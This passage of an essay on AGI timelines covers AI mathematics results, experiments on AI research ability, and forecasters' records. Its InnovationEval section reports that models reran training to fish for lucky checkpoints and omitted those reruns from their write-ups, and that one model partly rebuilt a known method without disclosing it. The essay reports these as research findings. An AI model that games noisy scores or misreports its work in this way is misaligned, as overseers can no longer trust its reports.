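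They do show that experts can't reliably tell which problems need invention. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that in October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that a proof would not come before 2050 and would take a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Either Alpöge and Claude produced the new mathematics Tao expected, or the problem didn't need it.

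### The unit distance problem

An earlier proof, from May 2026, best shows how the work divides between AI and people. It concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

On a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, five steps along a row cover a distance of 1, and so do three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each such point now has 12 others at distance 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Finer grids can raise the number per point without limit, but only very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough.

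An unreleased OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, with n as large as one likes, that have more than n^(1 + δ) such pairs. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes two mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to the same standard. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced on its own.

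The model produced a construction that went against what most people expected, along with the argument that it works. People posed the question and rewrote the proof to make it clear. Within a week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers had also adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture.

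The mathematician Trefor Bazett's article *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* identifies this as the sum-product conjecture. Adding the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in pairs gives few different sums, but multiplying them in pairs gives many different products. The reverse is true for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The conjecture was that for any set of numbers, at least one of these two counts is nearly as large as possible.

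Mathematicians value an idea largely for what else they can do with it, and by that standard the model's idea was good. Yet in July Mantell and Stewart wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques. Both judgements can be right, because a technique that is standard in one area can be new to a particular problem.

A statistics result from later in the summer fits the same description. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 90 minutes to refute a 30-year-old assumption about a common method for limiting false positives. Edgar Dobriban, the statistician who gave it the problem, found its combination of known methods unusual but the outcome "not especially surprising", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*. Still, GPT-5.5 had failed after about 20 hours with several agents, so the combination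 was not easy to find. Much human invention also combines known things, so it is hard to locate the gap between it and results like this one.

The work on the sum-product conjecture is better evidence for a gap, because people noticed that the technique could be applied there. But OpenAI's model had a problem to solve, and perhaps nobody asked it what else the technique could do. The October prompts, which Zvi quotes, were likewise instructions to resolve the stated problem and present a full solution.

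AI can propose statements worth proving when researchers let it. Bazett describes a project in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. After extensive computer searches, AI conjectured a general pattern, proved it, and helped the researchers write the proof in a form a computer could check. The conjecture was new, but it came from work on a question the researchers had chosen.

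### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September more than two dozen Fields medallists published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls furious. More than 8,000 other mathematicians later signed it. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies using open problems as a benchmark can close off a line of research before it produces new techniques or questions.

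The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later was a good example of what they feared. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof, and that Alpöge gave Claude more credit than himself. Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from it and compared the approach to strip-mining.

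That verdict may not last. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression, and that some Fields medallists have started to understand it.

The letter is about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't show that AI is unable to invent. It is relevant to where new questions come from, though, because mathematicians usually find them while struggling with old ones, and a proof that arrives in three hours shortens that struggle. Tao warns that AI is using up the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This would be less worrying if AI posed good problems as fast as it solved them.

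People are also making the shortage worse. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with open conjectures, in case an AI company's bots collect them. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which mathematics stalls even though AI is far better at it than people. He stresses that this isn't a prediction.

### Inventing a training method

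Epoch AI tested invention more directly, in a field where it could matter a great deal. If AI could invent better ways to train AI, progress might speed up sharply. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment called InnovationEval:

1. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.
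2. It chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the SDPO paper, and cut off their internet access.
3. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and the task of inventing a training method that would beat a strong existing one.
4. Epoch AI compared each model's improvement over the existing method with SDPO's. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a model whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

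Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The full report, Owen (2026), gives Fable 5's figure as 2%.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the network). Its write-up barely mentioned these reruns, and Sol's write-up left out its own.

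The experiment has a built-in bias against the models, because people publish the methods that work. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not match SDPO either, and Epoch AI did not test one. The experiment also used only one invention.

Results from newer models are harder to interpret, because the SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

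This makes the 15% and 2% harder to interpret. If a model can't get the full gain even when it already has the idea, some of the shortfall must come from carrying out the work. Its failure without the idea therefore doesn't prove that it couldn't think of the idea.

### Judging which ideas are good

A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found the same thing in more detail. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. Each paper's authors, who had worked on the same question for months, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

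| Criterion | Paper on AI personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and two is a small sample. But a second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

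The agents' main weakness was in how they tested and pursued ideas, not in originality. They did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

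*IdeaTaste* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from far more data. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people took than at turning them into the concrete approaches people used. A mismatch might mean that the agents had seen something people missed, so experts also rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

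*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a good research idea. AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models had to pick the higher-scoring proposal in 92 pairs where the difference was clear. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing.

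With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points. The right answer is also only what experts preferred, and human research taste is real but less reliable than the word "taste" suggests. The experts' estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after they discussed them and the judgements they felt unsure of were dropped. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

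### Why quick checks matter

Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't write an acceptable conference paper have an odd mix of abilities. How quickly and reliably someone can check each kind of work probably explains much of the difference.

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. Lean can grade a proof, and a set of automatic tests can grade a program, so developers can run millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. Checking also helps after training. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in 500 tries is

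1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

This only helps if something can pick out the good attempt. Suppose that 1 idea in 100 is good, and that a judge is right about each idea 60% of the time. The judge approves 60% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones, so only about 1.5% of the approved ideas are good. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the share rises to 3.3%. TASTE measures choices between two proposals, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that people don't find good ideas by judgement alone either. People also try ideas out and drop the ones that fail.

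Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solved problems had Lean proofs, so mathematicians had to examine the rest some other way. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts, all without Lean proofs.

The same division appears in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and a program scores the result in all of them. InnovationEval also had a numerical score, but each measurement took an expensive training run and varied by chance, and the models took advantage of the variation. A check has to be fast, cheap and hard to fool, and checking a proof in Lean nearly meets all three conditions.

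On this account, AI should advance fastest in mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming, and more slowly in fields where questions have to be settled by experiment. Defector makes a similar prediction and points out that physics ultimately depends on experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity, though physicists have also been trying without success for about ninety years.

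Progress should be slowest in choosing questions, because it can take decades to find out whether a question was a good one, and experts disagree in the meantime. Thomas Bloom, who helped choose the problems for an Epoch AI benchmark, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of them were included.

However, developers could still use slow feedback for training. The record of science shows which questions people took up and which proved fruitful, and developers could train a model to predict this from what researchers knew at the time. The model would learn fashions along with good judgement, as research students do. It would need no new kind of network, only a training signal. The outcomes of past questions already provide one, though it is noisier than Lean's checks of proofs.

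## Forecasts drawn from the argument, and their record

To put a date on AGI, the critics must estimate how long it will take to find what they think AI lacks. Several have done so, and the best known of them has since changed his estimate a good deal.

### Chollet's estimates since 2024

On the day he and Knoop launched their prize in June 2024, Chollet told Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because OpenAI had caused the leading companies to stop publishing their research and had drawn nearly everyone into working on language models, which he called "an off-ramp on the path to AGI". He thought progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

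Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted the remark for TechRadar in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Chollet was comparing the real world with one in which OpenAI had behaved differently, so he gave no date for AGI and was not making a forecast. He did claim that the search for the missing method was going slowly because too few people were looking in the right places.

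In the same interview, Patel told Chollet that optimists agreed language models needed some kind of deliberate reasoning, but expected to add it within a couple of years, for instance by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet replied that this was the "very hard and unobvious part". He expected the solution to be a system that searches through possible programs, with neural networks guiding the search. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, though he didn't rule it out. Knoop expected the puzzles to take years to solve. Six months later, o3 passed 80% using the kind of training Patel had described.

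Chollet wasn't the only one to misjudge this. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, a 2024 forum post, had once thought that deliberate reasoning might be easy to add. The reader had become more doubtful because start-ups such as Auto-GPT had raised millions of dollars and made little visible progress. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so a year of public failures had been a poor guide to what the company was doing in private.

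Chollet had told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new to it. He did change his mind in 2025, and cut his estimate of the time to AGI to about five years. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* covers a talk from that year in which he called 2024 the turning point, because systems had begun to adapt to a task while solving it. He hadn't changed his view of scale, since GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models and still scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. He still believed that something had been missing, but he shortened his estimate because researchers had found part of it.

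In March 2026 Chollet put AGI at around 2030 or the early 2030s, much the same date he had given a year earlier. He was still working on a different method at his company, Ndea. Lightcone's podcast episode from that month, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), covers the company's plan to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs.

Shortly afterwards he said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, Astra's score should make AGI look closer than it did in March, unless he has decided the test was weaker than he thought.

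### Dates from other forecasters

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents still lacked several things, including continual learning and reliable computer use. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and based the ten years on his experience of how long such problems take. Many people took this as pessimistic, but according to a comment in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, hardly anything had changed except the label, since people now used "long timelines" for a view that had recently counted as short.

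Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected a much longer wait. In "The case for multi-decade AI timelines" (2025), he argued that reasoning models lacked many of the abilities a remote worker needs. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much, because researchers would still need a lot of computing power to test new ideas.

Shane Legg and Greg Brockman are among the optimists. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a run of scientific results that month. Earlier that year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quoted Brockman as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come "within the next couple years". By September he believed AGI had arrived.

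| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What the forecast is about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil | 2025 | Several decades | AI that can do all remote work |
| Patel | June 2025 | 50% by 2032 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade | AI agents that can work like an employee |
| Chollet | March 2026 | Around 2030 or the early 2030s | AI that learns as efficiently as a person |
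| Legg | November 2026 | 65% by 2028 | AGI |

Chollet's forecast date for general intelligence is now closer to Legg's than to Erdil's, even though Chollet called language models an off-ramp on the path to it. Evidently, a person's view of whether general intelligence needs more than scaled learning doesn't closely determine their forecast.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, shown in the last column, and other forecasts use still other definitions. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company meant a system that exceeds the most capable people, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI is already close to this description in mathematics but far from it in the kind of work Epoch AI tried to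 hand over.

A forecast on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. It defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, whether or not it has taken them. One commenter understood the forecast's central case to be that half of these jobs would be lost within ten years of AGI, and offered to bet on employment instead.

Definitions of AGI can also be very narrow. *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded old forecasts, includes one from the programmer Victor Taelin, who expected his own system to reach AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The forecast failed, but Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis would probably meet that definition.

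### Surveys of researchers

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey that critics cite most. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

This is good evidence that the critics' view of scale is mainstream, but not that AGI is far away, because a researcher could choose "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find a better approach within five years. "Current approaches" is also as ambiguous as "scale", since reasoning models were only a few months old and some respondents may not have counted them.

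In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of nearly seventy years suggests that the respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording.

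AI Impacts again surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late on a question within, or at least next to, their own field, which makes it hard to put much weight on their dates for AGI.

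### How the speed of discovery affects the date

A simple model shows what a forecaster needs to know. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that present methods have a 30% chance of being enough for AGI and that, if they are, AGI is 90% likely to arrive within ten years. If they aren't enough, AGI requires two new ideas, and researchers can only look for the second once they have the first. They find each idea at a constant yearly rate, r, and AGI arrives as soon as they have both. The chance of AGI within ten years is then

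0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × [1 − e^(−10r) × (1 + 10r)]

The part in square brackets is the chance of finding both ideas in time. It equals 1 minus the chance of finding none, e^(−10r), minus the chance of finding exactly one, 10r × e^(−10r).

Each idea takes an average of 20 years at a rate of 0.05 per year, a little under 7 years at 0.15, and 2 years at 0.5. The table gives the chance of AGI within ten years for each rate. The 30% column is the case above, and the other columns use different probabilities that present methods are enough.

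| Rate per year | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 9% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 49% | 58% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% |

The 0% column is for a critic who is certain that something is missing from present methods. That critic should give AGI within ten years a 9% chance or a 96% chance, depending entirely on how fast new ideas come. Whether present methods are enough makes almost no difference at the fastest rate, but it matters a lot at the slowest, because they are then the main hope of reaching AGI in time. So the premise affects the forecast, but on its own it is little help in predicting the date.

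Other assumptions matter too:

- If one idea is enough, the 58% in the middle of the table rises to 81%.
- If AGI takes four ideas, it falls to 32%, about the same as two ideas at the slowest rate.
- If researchers can look for both ideas at the same time, it rises to 69%.
- If it takes two years to build the system after the second idea, it falls to 51%.

Critics who expect a long wait therefore need evidence that new ideas come slowly or that many are still missing. Erdil and Karpathy at least address this directly. Chollet's complaint about OpenAI was also an argument that ideas would come slowly. It was reasonable, since a field in which everyone tries the same thing may well find fewer of them, but the next important idea came from OpenAI itself.

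History gives only a rough estimate of the rate at which researchers find new ideas. GPT-3 failed on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and o3 succeeded about four and a half years later. Counting that as one idea gives a rate of about 0.2 a year, which would imply a 69% chance of AGI within ten years. But a single discovery is compatible with a wide range of rates. Even at 0.05 a year, researchers would have about a one in five chance of finding at least one idea in four and a half years.

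The rate probably isn't constant either. It may rise as companies spend more and AI does more of the research, or fall if the easy ideas come first. Even if it is constant, nobody knows what it is, so each year without success is evidence that it is slow. In the 2024 interview, Knoop quoted a colleague's saying that "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". Someone who began by considering the three rates equally likely, and then saw five years pass without the first idea, should lower the chance of the fastest rate from 33% to 6% and raise that of the slowest to 58%. A quick success should shift the estimate toward the faster rates, as in Chollet's 2025 revision.

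### The Marcus and Brundage checklist

Most of these forecasts are hard to score because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as AGI. To avoid this problem, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks. They announced it in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

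| Level | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
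| The best in the world | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, but in January 2025 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

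*2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus also predicted no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count he was right, since he wrote on 3 September 2026, the day Astra came out, that no AI had yet succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. Three days later, according to Diario TI, he thought Astra might succeed at one or two.

That count may be too low, because a task can qualify as feasible under the bet even if no one has tried it. The judges decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest setting at a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

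Learning new video games is a plausible candidate, given Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3, though most commercial games are far more complicated. Checking proofs is another, since AI has written millions of lines of Lean. But the suggested standard for that task is strict, requiring 20 papers from different areas of mathematics to be converted without a failure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as a Nobel-level discovery, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude.

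Success on the list would be stronger evidence for AGI than failure would be against it. Marcus and Brundage agree that completing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. But an AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest, which almost no human could do. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if an AI matched a capable adult at nearly everything.

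### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, reviewed past forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

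| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

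Even AI 2027, a scenario that many readers found extreme, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

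Some forecasts were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. But OpenAI solved one of these problems nine months after that deadline, so the forecast was much closer to the actual date than the researchers' median of 2054.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that AI progress must be about to slow down, but they are a weaker guide to when AGI will arrive. Todd traces much of his error to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so forecasts of mathematics, programming and task length were all too low. These errors are closer to one mistake than to several independent ones, and the next 18 months could go differently.

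Most of the questions were also about tests on which existing methods were already improving. Forecasting how fast scores will rise on such a test is different from forecasting when someone will find a missing idea. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so an AI might prove it and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the largest errors in Todd's list were about an ability that matters less for AGI than it appears to.

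Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. If AGI is defined as outperforming people at most valuable work, employment is more relevant to it than a mathematics test is. But the lack of a large effect doesn't show that AI is far from being able to do the work, because companies take time to adopt new technology.

One can still use the scores to adjust a forecast. If company leaders take one to three times as long as they promise, Brockman's "couple years" from early 2026 becomes 2028 to 2032, which overlaps with Chollet's estimate. But the rule comes from promises about the next six months, so applying it to several years is a guess.

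### If the missing method arrives suddenly

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts that language models won't lead to AGI. People often take this claim as reassurance that there is plenty of time, but Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In the title of his 2025 essays, "Foom & Doom", "foom" is slang for a sudden jump in AI ability.

Byrnes thinks that language models will not reach AGI and that some other method will. The human brain shows that such a method exists, and he expects its core to be fairly simple. Researchers haven't worked it out yet, and he guesses that doing so will take 5 to 25 years. Until then, he expects systems based on it to look unimpressive next to language models and get little attention. Once one of them does something remarkable, he thinks that reaching superintelligence, an AI far better than people at essentially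 everything, might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. A team of 25 could do 30 person-years of work in about 14 months. The superintelligence could run in the large data centres that companies have already built for language models.

On this view, the critics' argument matters more for how gradually AGI arrives than for when. If language models are the route to AGI, people will probably see it coming, because each generation does a bit more than the last. If they aren't, their scores are weak evidence of how soon researchers will find a method that works, and AGI could arrive abruptly after a long quiet period. Patel holds a milder version of this view. The Dwarkesh Podcast site summarizes his December 2025 position as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

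Byrnes's conclusion depends on the core being simple. If AGI needs a dozen separate ideas that each help a little, progress will be gradual whatever the method. Chollet takes the possibility of a simple core seriously, since his Lightcone interview includes a segment on whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. But reasoning models, the most important new idea since 2024, improved language models and did not replace them. They caused a sudden jump on ARC-AGI-1 but took much longer to become useful for a full day's work.

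The large companies also watch for rival methods and have the money to copy them, so a new method might not stay obscure for long. That would shorten the quiet period, but it could make the change that follows even faster, because the method would get more computing power and researchers as soon as it showed promise.
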